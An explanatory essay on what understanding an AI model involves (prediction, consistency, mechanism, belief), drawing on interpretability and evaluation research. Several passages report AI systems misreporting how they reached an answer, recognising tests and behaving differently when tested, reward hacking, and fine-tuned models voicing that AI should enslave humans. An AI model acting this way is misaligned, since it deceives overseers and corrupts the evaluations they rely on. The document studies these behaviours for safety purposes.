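# What it means to understand an AI model without looking for a mind in it: prediction, consistency and explanation

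## What it can mean to understand a model

Understanding a machine learning model means knowing more about it than that it works, but people who study these models disagree about what else one must know. Some want to predict what a model will output. Others check whether its answers agree with one another, look for the cause of a particular answer, or try to find out what the model believes and wants. Each aim has its own standard of understanding, which is a test someone must pass to count as understanding the model. A person can pass one of these tests and fail another.

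Understanding models matters outside research because institutions use them to make decisions about people. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, points out that when nobody understands a system, it is harder to check for accuracy and fairness, and people have less chance of contesting decisions made with it. Sometimes people can't understand a system because a company keeps its code secret or because they lack technical training. But even developers with full access to the code cannot explain why some systems do what they do.

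Understanding a model here means understanding by an observer, the person or program studying it. Whether the model itself understands anything is a separate question, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses. The paper says a model has what it calls principled understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and develops a compact internal circuit that connects them. The observer's understanding does not depend on the model's. For example, an observer could fully understand a program that looked up every sum in a stored table, even though the program would understand nothing about addition.

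### What is inside a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words, numbers or parts of them, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. Those lists pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design, attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and other layers process the information at each position separately. The last layer estimates the probability that each token in the model's vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

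Weights are the strengths of the connections between a network's units, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes one input. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by the weights of their connections, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Each step is simple arithmetic, but a large model is hard to understand, partly because it can have hundreds of billions of connections and partly because a training procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer. The procedure repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on the training data.

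Developers can know every number in a model and still not understand its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare them to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Developers can compute the output for any input, repeat an experiment exactly and change any internal value without knowing what method the network uses. To describe this gap, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three levels of description from David Marr, who studied vision. The levels are the goal of a computation, the procedure and the form in which the machine holds its information, and, at the lowest level, the physical operations that carry out the procedure. For a neural network, people know essentially everything at the lowest level but have to discover the procedure.

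Anyone with a model's weights can run it and see how it answers a given input, but that doesn't help them predict its answer to the next one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. They argue that a good explanation is shorter than the observations it covers and lets someone reproduce them or predict new ones. They add that shortness is not enough, since a zip file is also compressed but may be no more enlightening than the original.

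### Five questions about one sum

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model answers 95 without writing out any steps.

Behavioural predictability is how well an observer can predict a model's output, scored on cases the observer has not seen. This sum is too easy a test, because anyone who can add will predict 95 if they trust the model to add correctly. That trust is reasonable for small sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports accuracies between 98.5 and 100 per cent on simple addition for four openly available models.

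Predicting a model's answers is a real test of understanding when the model gets them wrong. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 (newer models have since replaced all seven), to add two random numbers of equal length, with 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could write and run short programs. Most of the errors followed one of two patterns. In a misalignment error, the model shifted one number sideways before adding. In a close carry error, it carried a one when a column came to 9, so that 10 + 19 might come out as 39, or failed to carry when a column came to 10. Together, these patterns accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's.

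An observer can use patterns like these to forecast a model's answers. The close carry errors were largely independent of one another. If a model makes such an error on each borderline column with probability *p*, it avoids them all in a sum with *n* such columns with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 2 per cent and twenty borderline columns, that probability is about two in three. GPT-5 also did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, which Bie and colleagues connect with the way its software splits long numbers into three-digit tokens. In 36 + 59, the ones column adds up to 15, well away from the borderline, so the forecast remains 95.

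We can sometimes predict a model's behavior from a hypothesis about its internal workings. When a model adds numbers, it writes the total from left to right, so it must choose each digit before writing the ones to its right, even though those columns may produce a carry that changes it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models look only one column to the right to predict the carry. With two numbers this rarely fails, because the carry is in doubt only when that column's digits add up to exactly 9. With four numbers, the carry into that column can be as large as 3, so the carry out of it is in doubt whenever its digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9. If the proposal is right, accuracy should drop as models add more numbers, and it did in the paper's experiments.

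An observer can also check whether a model's answers to related sums agree, without knowing any right answer. This agreement is called internal consistency. If Claude gives 95 for 36 + 59, it should give 95 for 59 + 36 and 36 for 95 − 59. Different totals for the two orderings would show that at least one was wrong, but matching totals could both be wrong, as they would be if a model answered 94 each time. There is some reason to expect Haiku to give the same total for both orderings, since Lindsey and colleagues found a component in it that responds to a pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9 whichever comes first.

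Other facts may lack such a shared component. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and an unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, a researcher at the company, compares contradictory answers to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another, where it makes little sense to ask what the book really thinks. On that view, inconsistent answers are useful evidence about how a model works, but they need not depart from a settled opinion inside it.

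Lindsey and colleagues mainly wanted to find the mechanism that produced 95. A mechanism is the parts inside a network, and their organisation, that cause a given behaviour. They built a more legible stand-in for Haiku from 30 million components called features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of input, and traced which features influenced which. They found two parallel paths. On one, features for numbers of roughly the right size fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into a feature for totals near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending exactly in 6 and in 9 fed into a kind of lookup table, whose entry for that pair is a total ending in 5. Neither path contains the answer alone, but together they determine it, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

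The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text without a plus sign. In one example, the model had to supply the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first year was 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the feature took part in the calculation. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an internal value to see how it affects the output, is good evidence that the feature contributes to the answer. Observing that the feature was active at the right moment would not be enough to establish that.

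The picture is still incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, reports that even prompts of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Other models may add in other ways. *Modular Arithmetic* describes separate pathways for separate digit positions. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found four successive stages in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and the digits of the total become readable in its deeper layers before the model outputs them. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which covers sums of several numbers, reports that the internal state for a digit varies with the carry from the column to its right.

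Lindsey and colleagues also tried the quicker method of asking Claude how it got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features active as before, so Claude had not switched to the carrying method it described. Its reply is a plausible explanation, meaning one that people find convincing whether or not it describes what the model did. A faithful explanation would report what produced the output.

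Part of the reply is close to what the network does, which is to combine a 6 with a 9 and get a final 5. But the traced circuit has no carry, since the tens digit comes from the estimate of size. The *Polymer* experiment could not have settled this alone, because 9 + 9 carries a one just as 6 + 9 does. But when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the last-digit features in the original sum, the path that estimates size stayed mostly intact, which would be odd if the tens digit depended on a carry from the ones. The reply is still correct as arithmetic, and a pupil could learn from it why 95 is the right total. It is mistaken only about how this model got there.

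Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training data. It learned to do them through adjustments to its weights, and nothing in that process required its explanations to match its method. Some self-reports may still be informative. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models describe their calculations incorrectly, but also presents experiments in which models sometimes described their internal states accurately. An accurate report doesn't by itself prove that a model has inspected itself, since a model may correctly call itself a transformer because its training taught it to.

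The last question is whether Claude believes that the sum is 95. Saying that it does is mental-state attribution, which means describing a system as having beliefs, desires or intentions. This is the only one of the five questions whose value is disputed, and researchers also disagree about what would settle it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, find no consensus on whether models of this kind have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take the possibility seriously and argue that language models meet key requirements of several philosophical theories of representation. Millière (2026) traces disputes over whether models have human-like capacities or only match shallow patterns to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. More experiments on addition seem unlikely to resolve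 those disagreements.

The case for asking what a model believes rests on how people deal with one another. They work out what somebody believes and wants, and use it to anticipate or influence what that person does. Friedman and Duede doubt that a search for belief-like states inside the network can support the same practice for models. One of their reasons is that a person can accept a claim as good enough to act on without believing it. Acceptance shifts with what is at stake, while belief is supposed to respond to evidence and not to the stakes. A researcher who found a signal inside Haiku that marked 95 as correct would not yet know whether it resembled belief or acceptance. Finding out would mean watching what the model does with the total in many settings, and a sceptic can ask what the word "belief" then adds to the record of behaviour.

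### Knowing that and understanding why

Philosophers distinguish understanding from knowing that something is so. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can know that it is raining just by looking, without any idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding is usually harder to get and involves grasping how things connect. The entry quotes Robert Nozick, who thought that understanding a thing means placing it "in a network of possibility", which includes the connections it would have had if events had gone differently.

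Anyone who has run the model on the sum knows that it outputs 95. Someone who understands why should also be able to say what would happen if part of the mechanism changed. Suppose a researcher replaced the lookup entry for 6 and 9 with the entry for 1 and 2 and left the estimate of size alone. A person who thinks in terms of the two paths would expect 93, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 3. A person who trusted Claude's own account would expect 83, since 1 + 2 leaves nothing to carry. A person who had only memorised the sentence "Haiku adds on two paths" might have no expectation.

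People can feel that they understand something without understanding it. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel warned that an explanation may resolve someone's puzzlement and still be scientifically inadequate. Henk de Regt later argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Claude's story about carrying the one is well suited to producing this feeling because it describes the method most of its readers learned at school.

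Philosophers agree less about whether understanding requires a true account. In *An Anatomy of Understanding*, Elgin (2023) observes that science uses models, idealisations and distortions to make its subjects intelligible, and concludes that understanding a subject cannot consist only of true beliefs. *The truth about better understanding?* replies to Elgin by defending the view that understanding depends on truth. The literature on AI is divided in the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it, and that an explanation of a network must match the network's internal steps as well as its outputs. Fleisher holds that a simplified model of an AI system can give real understanding even if it uses a different algorithm and sometimes produces a different output from the original.

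The account of the two paths is itself a simplification. The stand-in for Haiku reproduces the original's activations only approximately, the researchers grouped its features by hand, and they took the behaviour of the attention layers as given. They therefore repeat their interventions in Haiku itself to check that their findings hold there. A strict reader could say that such an account gives understanding to the extent that it is accurate, while a permissive reader could say that its omissions make it usable. Neither has to accept the story about carrying as an equally good simplification. On Fleisher's view, the story could describe a different algorithm from Haiku's without being disqualified, but it still leads us to expect the wrong result in cases like the swap to 1 and 2.

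### Who is asking, and what for

How accurate and detailed an understanding must be may depend on who wants it. Fleisher defines an interpretable system as one that the relevant stakeholders can understand, and counts among them the developers, the organisations that deploy the system and, most importantly, the people its decisions affect. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Life scientists study ecosystems, organs and molecules, and none of these is the only level at which mechanisms can be found. Similarly, the most useful way to divide a network depends on the researcher's aim, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception.

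Williams and colleagues also object to treating the study of behaviour and the study of mechanisms as rivals, because how a system fails is a clue to how it works. The research on addition supports this view, since close carry errors are what we would expect from a model that looks only one column ahead.

A bookkeeper deciding whether to rely on a model's totals needs to know how often it errs and on what kinds of sums, but does not need to know how its circuits work. An engineer who wants to eliminate the errors needs to know how the model handles three-digit tokens and how it predicts a carry. An auditor whose only evidence is the model's written account of its own working needs to establish whether that account is faithful, which correct totals alone do not show.

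## Predicting what a model will do

Forecasting a model's behaviour requires choosing a forecaster, the information available to it, the inputs the forecast covers and a scoring method. The forecaster can be a person or another program. It may have the model's past answers, a description of the new task, the model's weights, or an explanation of one of the model's earlier answers. The forecaster commits to a prediction, usually a probability, before seeing the output.

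A common scoring rule, the log score, averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to each actual outcome. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly. A forecaster who knows only this, and gives every question a 90 per cent chance of a correct answer, scores 0.325. A forecaster who can tell which questions the model will get wrong, and puts 99 per cent on the right outcome each time, scores 0.01. Any forecast needs to be compared with a baseline like the flat 90 per cent, because someone who always guesses "correct" about this model will be right nine times in ten while knowing nothing about individual questions.

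Forecasters may try to predict a model's average performance, its answer to one input, or its rare behaviour. Average performance is the easiest to predict, because a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) measures it directly, as long as future questions resemble the old ones. But an average is little help in predicting any one answer. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8 per cent on problems from an American mathematics competition. Someone who knows only that figure has to make the same forecast for an easy problem as for a hard one. Rare behaviour is hard to predict because the tests may contain no examples of it.

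### How people guess where a model will succeed

Most forecasts about models are informal. Someone watches a chatbot handle a few questions and decides what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these guesses and what they do to a model's usefulness. The standard measure of a model *f* is

Σ *p*(*x*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

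where *p*(*x*) is how often question *x* comes up and *t* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Vafa and colleagues replace *p*(*x*) with *h*(*x* | *f*), which is how often people give the model question *x* once they have formed a view of what it can do.

With this change, a better model can do worse in use. In one of their examples, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, fails at single-variable calculus. The second model can answer everything the first can and more. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it single-variable problems too, while nobody gives calculus to the arithmetic model.

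To find out how people generalise, the researchers ran an online survey with questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change it. In later rounds, the researchers therefore favoured pairs that were likely to change people's estimates. They collected 18,972 responses in all.

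People revised their estimates in a pattern that BERT, a small language model from 2018, could learn from their responses. Given one pair that changed someone's estimate and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a baseline that used only whether the model's earlier answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that people revise more often after seeing a wrong answer, with an average predicted chance of 46 per cent, against 32 per cent after a right one.

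Vafa and colleagues compared these estimated beliefs with the real answers of eight models. When they counted right and wrong answers equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they weighted mistakes so heavily that a user should rely on a model only if at least 99 per cent sure it will answer correctly, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392. They attribute this to people being overconfident in capable models. For instance, Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly, and respondents who saw that answer became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

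The reversal at the top of the scale is weak evidence. The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the human beliefs were BERT's predictions. Real users also see more than one answer before they decide. Newer models have replaced all eight, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's guesses to change with experience. But the argument about *h*(*x* | *f*) doesn't depend on those models, because a user needs to know where a model fails as well as how often.

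### Forecasting the answer to one question

Zhou and colleagues try to replace such guesses with measurement. They wrote 18 rubrics that rate what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and the ability to model other minds. Most ratings run from 0 to 5 or above. A classic false-belief puzzle, in which Sally looks for a marble where she left it because she didn't see Anne move it, may rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied all 18 rubrics to each of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

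The researchers ran 15 language models on the questions and worked out each model's ability on each scale from how its success fell as the demand rose. They could then compare a model's abilities with the demands of a new question. If a model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales and a question has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), they would predict failure, because the second scale requires 4 and the model reaches only 2. The comparison gives a reason for the prediction and suggests what would have to change for the model to succeed.

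Some of the scales describe features of a test that have nothing to do with ability. One rates how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised a common one from its training data. Another rates volume. An exercise of ten simple additions needs no more skill than a single addition. But if the exercise counts as correct only when all ten answers are right, a model that gets each sum right 98 per cent of the time will pass only about 82 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues also record how easily a model could guess the answer, as it might on a multiple-choice question.

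The best forecasts came from a separate program, called an assessor, trained to predict success from the ratings. It beat assessors that used the text of the questions instead of the ratings, especially on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training. Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks is harder, but it is also more useful because people use models for things that no benchmark covers. *Scales++ (2025)* later used 16 of the scales to pick smaller sets of test questions, which makes a model cheaper to evaluate.

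The method still needs a new model's test results before anyone can forecast that model's answers. It also explains behavior in terms of abilities rather than mechanisms. Knowing that a model "lacks quantitative reasoning" helps a user predict trouble with hard sums, but it doesn't help an engineer identify the close carry errors that make models fail at long additions.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in tests

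Suppose a model passes all of 3,000 tests. If it fails on a fraction *p* of such inputs, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.001. A model with a higher failure rate would pass every test less than 5 per cent of the time, so the result gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. More generally, *n* tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/*n*. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

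This guarantee is modest for a popular product. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models handle billions of queries a day. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, every billion queries would bring a million failures. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, a developer would need three million tests without a failure, and even that rate would allow a thousand failures per billion queries. The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the tests, so three thousand polite questions in English give no evidence of how the model responds when an attacker repeatedly rewords a request.

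Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by looking at how close the model came to failing. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once might answer it on another try. The researchers call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate this probability for every query in a test set and use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

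The forecast relies on how these extremes change with the number of queries *n*. As *n* grows, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks towards zero as a power of *n*. Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a 1 in 10<sup>6</sup> chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 1 in 10<sup>4</sup> chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer could therefore forecast the risk before observing any dangerous answers.

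The main experiments asked Claude models for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 100 could mean anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. Across all the test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ones, underestimated it 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

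Small risks can also add up over many queries. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues assumed that users would send the same kinds of query as the testers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI instead start from real use. They take conversations that people had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model labels the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model, and the researchers check it against real traffic after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

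When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would go up or down in 12 of 13 cases. A baseline built from difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave was correct in 7 of the 13.

A simpler method, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, did much better. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had no significant advantage over it overall. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but the previous model's rates would probably correlate well too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every release.

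The largest error was for calculator hacking, a kind of reward hacking (earning a good score by a shortcut that the developers didn't intend). The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, particularly in the tools the model could use. They estimate that perfectly copying the product's environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. OpenAI still uses the approach, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it alongside fixed tests and monitoring.

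### When training changes the model

All these methods predict the behaviour of an existing model. Developers also want to predict what a change in training will do before they make it, and those predictions can be badly wrong.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. On a selection of open-ended questions that had nothing to do with programming, the model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original GPT-4o gave almost none. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the effect disappeared, even though the code was the same.

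The training data contained nothing about enslaving anyone, so a forecaster who assumed that a model learns only what its examples show would have expected bad code and little else. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that these models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so a test for ordinary misuse might also have missed the change.

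The effect is easier to forecast now that people know about it. Researchers have reproduced it in several families of openly available models by training them on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. They describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions, which makes such predictions useful. But anyone making them already knows that some answers will go wrong, whereas the experts in the survey had the harder task of anticipating a kind of failure that nobody had described to them.

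### When the model notices the test

Predicting a model's behaviour from tests relies on the model behaving in use as it does in tests. This may not hold if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from this testing that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

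Researchers can look for evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested. They need to compare that count with how often the model does the same in ordinary use, because a model that suspected a test everywhere could not save its good behaviour for tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a new model, Beam. Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in real use, except in one set of tests designed to break its safeguards. The developers add that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

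Figures for an older model suggest that this happens often. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72 and 11 per cent. So a monitor that reads only what the model writes could record a fall in awareness when the model is in fact recognising more evaluations.

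Researchers disagree about how much this awareness changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes an experiment with a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in 7 per cent when an extra line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice calls the work very tentative and chose the line because it had looked the most revealing in earlier experiments, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

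In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI got a different result. They compared six models in safety tests with the same models making similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and harmed them if it was wrong. This suggests that a model's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. The two studies may be compatible, since the line in peralice's experiment about the benchmark measuring behaviour also hinted at a purpose.

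Other results point to small effects in many models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1 percentage point between the two settings. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured. For example, a model might be able to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations when asked, but not do so unprompted or act on the difference.

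A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it is being tested, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). A developer therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the automated audits, readings of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, but the report hardly estimates how differently the model would have chosen without that awareness.

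Tests also provide weaker evidence about rare failures when the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests without a failure, and the model recognises 80 per cent of them as evaluations, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6. If only the other 600 count as evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200. Even that bound may be too low, because the model may have recognised some of the 600 without the developer detecting it, and those tests may be unusual in other ways.

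Some researchers alter a model's activations to try to suppress its awareness of being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues avoid much of the problem by using real conversations. In their simulations, signs of evaluation awareness were about as common as in actual traffic and much less common than in traditional tests. This method works for behaviour that shows up in ordinary conversations, but it helps less with dangerous situations that developers have to invent.

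### Why good predictions may not be enough

Someone might predict a model's behaviour perfectly without understanding the model. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and gives the next line from it. Block argued that this machine could converse like a person and still have no intelligence. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

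Block was writing about whether machines are intelligent, but a similar table could be used to predict a model's outputs. Suppose someone had a list of every prompt and what Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs for it. They could predict the output for any prompt correctly, including 95 for 36 + 59. But they could not learn from the list that Haiku combines an estimate of the sum's size with a lookup of last digits, or what would happen if a researcher replaced the lookup entry for 6 and 9.

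One reply is that nobody could have such a list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. Anyone who forecasts well on new inputs must have found some pattern to use in place of the list. This fits the link Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw between understanding and compression, and it explains why forecasters have to score themselves on cases they haven't seen.

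The reply shows that a good forecaster must contain a pattern, but not that anyone understands the pattern. An exact copy of Haiku is vastly smaller than the list and would forecast Haiku's outputs as well as anything could. A researcher could even use the copy to forecast the effects of changing the lookup entry, by making the same change in it. But having a second copy of Haiku doesn't help anyone understand it. Prediction counts as understanding only if the person can make the forecast by following the reasons for it.

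That requirement may reduce accuracy. Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of science, describes the trade-off in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (2021). Neuroscientists who study the motor cortex and the visual system can predict brain activity more accurately with artificial neural networks than with older, simpler models. But they can't follow how the networks work, as they can with the simpler models. Chirimuuta argues that scientists therefore give up some understanding of the brain when they choose the more accurate model. Like Elgin and Fleisher, Chirimuuta thinks that simplified models can provide understanding without being strictly true.

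Zhou and colleagues' work contains evidence both for and against a trade-off between legibility and accuracy. A person can compare a model's 18 abilities with the demands of a question and see why the model is forecast to fail, but the researchers recommend the trained assessor for better forecasts. On unfamiliar tasks, however, the assessor that used the readable ratings predicted better than the ones that didn't, perhaps because an opaque program can rely on quirks of its training questions that don't carry over to new ones. The trade-off may therefore be common but not universal, and it may be weakest on unfamiliar tasks, where forecasters most need help.

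*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes networks with internal differences that no test of their outputs could reveal. Each small network draws one picture, such as a skull, by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used standard training to make other networks draw the same pictures. The only inputs are the points of one picture, so the researchers could compare the outputs on all of them, and the outputs were essentially the same.

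The networks looked very different inside. In the bred skull network, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth or make an eye wink while the rest of the face stayed intact. Changes to the conventionally trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense for a skull. Kumar and colleagues call its internal organisation fractured, because it handles related things separately, and entangled, because it mixes things that should be independent. They suggest that large models may have the same defect, which could make them worse at generalising and learning new things.

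As long as the weights stay fixed, the difference in internal organisation doesn't matter to someone who wants to know only what these networks draw, because it doesn't show anywhere in the picture. But developers usually train a language model further before long, and what a network does after that depends on its internal organisation as well as its present outputs. Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from tiny networks, and it doesn't establish that fractured organisation causes surprises such as emergent misalignment. It does show why someone who has predicted today's model perfectly may predict it poorly after the next round of training.

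## Checking whether a model's answers agree with one another

Scoring a model's answers usually requires knowing the right ones. Tests of internal consistency compare the model's answers only with one another, so they can be used even when nobody knows the right answers. For example, nobody can yet grade a prediction about 2040, and no human can reliably grade a single move by a chess program that beats every grandmaster.

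*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) sets out the approach in general form. Under a consistency rule, if questions are related in a certain way, their true answers must be related in a corresponding way. For example, a football team cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so its chance of surviving must be at least as high as its chance of winning. If a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the numbers is wrong, though the rule doesn't show which.

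Consistency checks can find mistakes even in programs that no human can beat. Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating a board without pawns or castling makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move its estimate of Black's chances fell to zero. Letting the program search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

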